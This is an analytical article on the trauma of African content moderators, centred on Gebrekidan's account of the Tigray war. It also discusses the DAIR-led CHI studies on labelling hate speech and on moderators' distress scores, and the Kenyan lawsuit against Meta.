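The Tigrayan moderators saw footage from places where their families might be. "Arsema" was in Mekelle when the air strikes began. She escaped through the neighbouring Afar region to Addis Ababa and then reached Nairobi, where she kept hearing jets in her head. Tigray's telephone lines were cut, so she could not tell her parents that she had arrived safely. About two weeks later, a friend told her that a company wanted Amharic and Tigrinya speakers, and she prayed that she would get the job.

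Arsema says she already had post-traumatic stress when she reached Kenya. She complains that nobody warned her what the work might add to it. On the production floor, any video could show someone she knew. Adio Dinika, one of the project's organisers, describes such a case in Noema's *The Human Cost Of Our AI-Driven Future*, in which a Tigrayan moderator came across his cousin's body. Dinika also helped edit Gebrekidan's report, so the two accounts are not wholly independent.

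Gebrekidan writes that the company refused most of the Tigrinya team annual leave or extra wellness time and limited their counselling however bad the footage was. Team leaders turned down some requests for a break because the group as a whole had already taken too many. A group that needed more breaks because its content was worse could therefore be refused them.

Gebrekidan had been through much of what her colleagues describe in this part of the report, which probably made it easier for them to confide in her. It may also have made their stories sound more alike, as she compiled them with her own in mind.

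Miceli concludes from her inquiry that the platforms' failure to hire enough moderators and protect their mental health made it impossible to stem the hate effectively, and she lists the lynching of civilians among the consequences. Gebrekidan's figures show that the Tigrinya team was very small, but not how many dangerous posts a larger or healthier team would have removed, or whether it would have done so in time.

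### What she wants from Meta and from governments

Gebrekidan thinks human moderation will continue and that companies could make it much safer. She wants them to hire professional psychiatrists and tell applicants honestly what the job involves. She thinks Meta should answer for the psychological harm and lawmakers should stop technology companies from exploiting data workers through intermediaries. She also asks for public recognition of moderators, who risk their health so that others do not have to see the same content.

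The legal demands are broad, and she does not draft a rule or set a limit on exposure. Her colleagues' complaints suggest more concrete changes, such as enough counsellors on every shift, breaks that workers don't have to beg for, and seating that doesn't put their distress in full view of one another.

To show that Meta could afford all this, she writes that it makes $2.5 billion in revenue every day, linking to a marketing website rather than the company's accounts. That figure is nearly seven times too high. Meta's revenue in 2023 was about $135 billion, or $0.37 billion a day. The mistake hardly affects her argument, because at $1.50 an hour, wages for all 260 moderators came to about $3,100 per eight-hour shift, less than Meta's revenue in one second.

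### The Bot Populi article of 2025

Gebrekidan returned to the subject in an article dated 29 April 2025 for Bot Populi, an online publication on technology and social justice. After the 60 Minutes broadcast, family and friends had called to support her, but most of the calls came from people asking where they could apply for such a job. "Did they not hear what we said?" she writes. She decided that they had heard, but were desperate enough to want the work anyway.

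The calls complicate her demand for honest recruitment, which protects people who can afford to turn a job down. These callers had already heard about the trauma on television. She gives no source for her figure of 40% unemployment in Africa, which is far above official estimates. But her point does not depend on that figure, and it helps explain why she now puts more weight on labour law. She has attended workshops where civil society groups discussed how to make the industry fairer and safer, and she asks African governments to regulate it.

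The article is also more personal. She describes migraines and nightmares, and says that after her diagnoses she found it hard to be around people. She writes that admitting to such illness was even harder for an immigrant woman with no support system in a society where mental health is taboo. She herself calls what happened in Tigray a genocide against "our own people", whereas her report had attributed the word "genocide" to others.

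Besides Meta, she criticizes TikTok, the outsourcing company Teleperformance and the platforms that offer piecework to Venezuelan migrants. She argues that an AI company cannot call itself responsible if it neglects the people who train its systems, and she thinks companies choose to neglect them. She also says the AI that moderators helped train is taking people's jobs. In 2024 she wrote that human moderation "won't cease to exist". Now she expects the traumatic work to last until AI is "fully advanced", which leaves open the possibility that machines will eventually do it.

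## Two joint studies of moderation, 2025 and 2026

In her report, Gebrekidan described bitter arguments over hate speech and widespread illness among her colleagues, but she could not establish from her interviews how best to settle such arguments or how common the illness was. She then co-wrote two studies on these questions, published in 2025 and 2026 in the proceedings of CHI, a leading academic conference on how people and computers interact. Nuredin Ali Abdelkadir, a doctoral candidate at the University of Minnesota and a researcher at DAIR, led both studies, and Gebrekidan is the fifth author of each.

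It is unclear how much of the work Gebrekidan did. Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues write in *Beyond Content Exposure* (2026) that former moderators on the team informed the design of the second study and met the other researchers weekly to discuss what the interviews meant. Gebrekidan was presumably one of them. The researchers also note that her 2024 report was shortlisted for the True Story Award, a journalism prize. Abdelkadir, writing under a shorter name, says in *How Tech Platforms Fail to Protect Societies in Conflict Regions* (Ali, 2026) that activists, journalists and one former moderator labelled the posts for the first study. He does not identify the moderator. Gebrekidan could have been one of the journalists or the moderator, but she may have worked only on the interviews or the text.

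### Labelling posts about the war

The 2025 paper, *The Role of Expertise in Effectively Moderating Harmful Social Media Content*, examines what people need to know to judge posts about the Tigray war. The team searched Twitter, now X, for keywords and collected 5.5 million posts. Iyer (2025) describes the annotation process in *What a New Study Reveals About Content Moderation in Tigray*. Each week, seven annotators received a random batch of 55 posts, a number meant to keep the work under an hour and limit their distress. They labelled the posts using a codebook based on X's own rules about hateful conduct, violent speech, harassment, violent groups and the glorification of violence. They then met to discuss the posts they had labelled differently, noted the reason for each disagreement and decided on a final label.

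In four months the annotators labelled 340 posts and held five of these meetings. At 55 posts an hour, they spent about 65 seconds on each, slightly more than the 50 seconds a Sama moderator reported for a ticket. allAfrica's *Ethiopia* reports that they had no time limit, but their main advantages were probably that they worked for an hour a week instead of eight hours a day and could go back to the hard posts together.

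The annotators disagreed on 71% of posts at first and on 40% after the five meetings. The first figure may sound worse than it is. If all seven labelled every post and one dissenter was enough to count as a disagreement, annotators who each independently chose the usual label 84% of the time would still disagree on about 70% of posts (1 − 0.84⁷ ≈ 0.70).

The fall to 40% could mean that the meetings resolved disputes over posts the group had already labelled, or that the annotators disagreed less about new posts after arguing over the early ones. Ali writes that the experts labelled posts "through multiple rounds", which fits the second reading slightly better. It would also be the more useful result, because the discussions would have taught people something they could apply elsewhere.

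### Majority votes and discussion

Commercial moderation teams often settle disagreements by majority vote. The researchers found that 51% of the labels produced by voting differed from those the annotators reached through discussion.

For example, one Amharic post said "Clean the cockroaches", and not all the annotators flagged it. One who had been in Tigray during the communications blackout missed its meaning. Another, who lived abroad and had been archiving hateful posts, recognised it quickly, because the Ethiopian government and its allies regularly called Tigrayans cockroaches. If just two of the seven annotators knew this, a vote would have cleared the post five to two, but in a discussion those two could have explained the usage and persuaded the others.

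But discussion can spread mistakes in the same way. A confident or senior annotator may talk the others into agreeing on a wrong label, and Iyer notes that in some cases one annotator convinced the rest. The 51% shows that the method matters, but the team had no independent set of correct answers to determine which method was right.

Outside evidence can help classify some posts. The annotators classified a post with the hashtag #FakeAxumMassacre as denial of a violent event, and survivors and outside investigators had confirmed that the massacre took place. Investigations of that kind cannot determine whether a phrase is dehumanising, and the annotators struggled to agree on this.

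The choice of annotators matters too. The project's web page, DAIR's *Effective Moderation of Social Media to Curb Genocidal Content*, calls the war the deadliest genocide of the century. It cites a more cautious report by the New Lines Institute, a US think tank, which finds "a reasonable basis to believe" that Ethiopian and Eritrean forces committed genocide. If the annotators shared DAIR's view of the war, they may have found it easier to agree. A good test would be to give the same posts to a second group with different politics and see whether its discussions led to the same labels.

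### The meaning of "Woyane"

"Woyane" is a Tigrinya word for "revolutionary". Eritreans use it for the TPLF, Tigray's ruling party, but Tigrayans do not. During the war, the Ethiopian government and its allies often used the Amharic equivalent to imply that all Tigrayans were members of the party.

The meaning of a post saying that the Woyane must go can depend on who wrote it. From an Eritrean, it would probably be an attack on a political party, which platforms tend to protect less than an ethnic group. From a supporter of the Ethiopian government, it could be a demand to drive out a whole people. A moderator who knew only the dictionary meaning of "Woyane" might read both posts as attacks on revolutionaries and leave them up. The annotators learned about these differences only when they discussed why they had disagreed over a post containing the word.

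Moderators who know the different meanings may still misjudge a post, because they often cannot tell who wrote it. The dialect and the other accounts that share the post may give clues. Ali includes knowledge of dialects and familiarity with particular online networks among eight kinds of expertise that moderators need. No annotator had all eight. Journalists were better at spotting misinformation, and activists at recognising slurs. A wrong guess about the author could still reverse the decision, though an explicit call for killing should break the rules whether it targets a party or a people.

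### How an outsourcing company handled disagreement

The team also interviewed 15 moderators who worked on African markets for a large platform, through an outsourcing company that the paper calls "OutModeration". Iyer describes them as former moderators and Ali as current ones. The company hired people for their languages and tested their cultural awareness with questions about public figures and events, whose answers anyone could look up. When it was short of staff, moderators had to review content in languages or dialects they did not know. Disputes went to a majority vote, which the larger ethnic group could win every time, and the platform's representatives usually had the final say.

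Gebrekidan's account of Sama complicates the case for discussion. Her market held regular sessions on disputed posts, which often turned into arguments that managers could not settle. One likely reason is that Sama's moderators lost their bonus if their accuracy score fell too low. If that score measures agreement with an official answer, a moderator who spots a mistake in the answer has a reason to keep quiet. According to allAfrica, the 2025 paper makes a similar point and recommends that companies punish moderators less heavily for low scores. The study's annotators could disagree without losing pay. Moderators from communities at war would probably need at least that protection before meetings could help them.

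At 50 seconds a ticket, a single Sama moderator would get through 340 posts in less than five hours, so no platform could hold a meeting about every post. It could, however, discuss the words that keep causing disputes and add what it learned to its rules. The paper recommends frequent meetings of this kind, a role for moderators in writing policy, and annual public reports on moderation. X did not respond to the study, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

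### The case over hate speech on Facebook

The study looked at how to label posts and did not measure the harm they caused. Kenya's High Court is considering that question in a case that Abrham Meareg, Fisseha Tekle and the Katiba Institute brought against Meta on 14 December 2022, alleging that its algorithms amplified hate during the war. Meareg's father was killed after posts about him spread on Facebook. Tekle, a legal adviser at Amnesty International, says he cannot safely return to Ethiopia because users falsely called him a TPLF agent. The court accepted jurisdiction because Facebook then had a content review centre in Nairobi, the Sama operation that employed Gebrekidan. The hearing set for 12 November 2026 concerned only the petitioners' request to add new evidence, so it could not settle whether Meta was liable. Gathimba wrote that the truce in Tigray had collapsed by then.

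### A survey of 134 moderators

For the second study, the team distributed a survey through online groups of African moderators. After excluding 14 people who answered in under five minutes, it had 134 respondents from 12 countries. The team did not recruit anyone still moderating for Meta, because journalists had recently exposed the company's secret new site and workers there might be closely watched.

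The main measure was CORE-10, a ten-item questionnaire about how a person has felt over the past week. Each answer scores from 0 to 4, and a higher total means more distress. The preprint gives the maximum as 35, but ten answers of up to 4 points make 40. Scores of 20 to 24 are moderate-to-severe, and scores of 25 or more are severe.

| Group | People | Mean CORE-10 score | In the two highest bands |
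|---|---|---|---|
| All African respondents | 134 | 21.9 | 55% |
| Former Meta moderators | 49 | 25.9 | 78% |
| Former TikTok moderators | 34 | 21.1 | 47% |
| Current TikTok moderators | 44 | 17.2 | 32% |
| Comparison sample from other regions | 160 | 10.69 | Not given |

The comparison sample comes from Spence and DeMarco's survey of moderators in Asia, Europe and the Americas. Its mean score was 11.2 points lower than the African group's. The standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the mean, was 8.6 in the African group and 7.21 in the comparison sample. Combining the two gives about 7.9, so the gap between the means is about 1.4 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average African respondent would be more distressed than about 92% of the comparison sample.

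A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the two groups differ in more than geography. Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, report that Spence and DeMarco recruited from a technology company's pool of moderators. Abdelkadir's team recruited through workers' own groups, many linked to unions, and 62% of its respondents had already left the job. The 44 current TikTok moderators make a fairer comparison. Their mean is still 6.5 points above the other sample's, a large difference of about 0.9 standard deviations.

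Recruitment could still explain some of what remains. Distressed moderators may have been keener to answer a survey about mental health. Abdelkadir and colleagues warn that secrecy agreements and fear of retaliation may have kept some people from taking part, and that recruiting through private groups may have missed moderators with few ties to those groups.

### Meta, TikTok and life after moderation

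The preprint, dated March 2026, contains an error that affects its comparison of the two platforms. It gives a mean of 21.1 for TikTok moderators and puts 47% of them in the two highest bands, but these figures are for former TikTok moderators alone. Weighting the two subgroups by size gives a mean of about 18.9 for all 78 TikTok moderators, with 38% in the two highest bands. The preprint's own totals confirm the error, because 47% of 78 is about 37 people, and adding the 38 from Meta makes 75, while it reports only 74 in those bands across the whole survey.

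The corrected gap between Meta and TikTok is about 7 points, but all the Meta respondents were former moderators, and at TikTok former moderators were more distressed than current ones. The team therefore used a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. Once the model accounted for factors such as current employment and exposure to harmful content, the platforms differed by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.

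That doesn't show that the two companies treated moderators equally well. The model also controlled for the use of medication or drugs, and the people who used them scored 7 points higher. If work for Meta made people ill and they then took medication, the model would understate the harm. The survey included no current Meta moderators, so it cannot show what the job is like now.

Former TikTok moderators scored about 4 points higher than current ones. The paper treats this as evidence of lasting damage, and some of the interviews support that reading. But each person took the survey only once. Perhaps the most distressed moderators were the most likely to leave, or perhaps losing the job caused the distress. Former moderators who had found other work scored 4.1 points lower than those who had not, though being less distressed may also have helped them find it. To separate these explanations,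 researchers would have to follow the same people before and after they left.

### Work permits, secrecy and wellness programmes

The researchers interviewed 15 of the respondents, choosing them partly for the detail of their survey answers. Five had moderated for Meta, five had formerly moderated TikTok and five still did. Some of what they said repeats Gebrekidan's report, including its accounts of misleading job adverts and mild training videos, but they said more about immigration.

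Many moderators had moved abroad on short permits that the outsourcing company was supposed to replace with longer ones, but some of the replacements never came. "Badru", a current TikTok moderator, went to the Kenyan immigration office several times and found that it had not received the right documents. He believes his employer held up the process on purpose. Police officers who stopped him asked for money if he could not show an identity card, and he became afraid whenever he saw an officer. The companies also promised to pay for a yearly trip home, but moderators with expired permits could not safely take it.

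The secrecy agreements also cut moderators off from their families' help. They covered the name of the platform, the location of the office and the type of content, so moderators could not explain why they were distressed. Stigma made this worse. "Zeyneb", who used to moderate for TikTok, said that people would judge her for watching such material even if it was her job. "Nathan", a former Meta moderator, thought he could have talked to his mother more easily if the public had understood how the work protected them.

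All 15 interviewees found the employers' wellness programmes unhelpful. They did not trust the counsellors to keep what they said private. Zeyneb said that counsellors passed information to managers, who then victimised the moderators concerned. This allegation is more direct than anything in Gebrekidan's report, but the paper gives no documents or reply from an employer that would help to test it. "Tanisha" worked out that, with 20-minute sessions, two therapists could see at most 42 people a day between them, from a shift of more than 200. With 30-minute sessions, they would see 28. Moderators who had left could call a hotline in Kenya, but "Pauline", who had gone home to South Africa, could not afford the calls.

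Some therapists asked managers to improve conditions, but the managers did not act. This supports the paper's call for regular assessments by outside clinicians, but managers could also ignore those clinicians if the clinicians have no power to change a moderator's workload. The authors also want secrecy agreements to let workers talk to relatives and therapists about the emotional toll, and employers to cover mental health care for 6 to 12 months after a moderator leaves.

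*Beyond Content Exposure* argues that conditions like these help drive the mental health crisis. The interviews make this plausible, but the regression included no measure of work permits, secrecy or the quality of counselling, so the survey cannot show how much the working conditions added to distress. The regression did include exposure to harmful content, and more frequent exposure was associated with more distress.

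### Evidence from outside Africa

Gauthier and colleagues, psychologists at the University of Washington, studied the question independently and published their results in November 2025. Their first sample was 166 moderators reached through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. The second was 45 people in the United States, some of them moderators and the rest data labellers or technical support workers who did not expect to see much graphic material. In the second study, trained interviewers made diagnoses, and participants answered further questions three months later.

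About 26% of the moderators in each sample probably had PTSD, and between 42% and 49% probably had depression. Both rates are high, though the PTSD rate is far lower than among the Kenyan claimants. The US moderators also had much more severe PTSD symptoms than the comparison group, by 1.5 standard deviations, although that estimate is rough with only 45 people. Neither Gebrekidan's report nor the African survey compared moderators with people in related jobs. This comparison makes it harder to blame the illness entirely on the kind of people who take such work.

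Gauthier's team also asked 13 questions about workplace culture, such as whether the company prioritized wellness and gave access to mental health services. Moderators who rated their workplace worse tended to be more depressed. Depressed people may judge an employer more harshly, so this does not prove that a bad workplace causes depression. But Gauthier's team recruited through companies and Abdelkadir's through workers' groups, so the two samples are unlikely to share the same bias, and both studies suggest that the workplace as well as the content can harm moderators.
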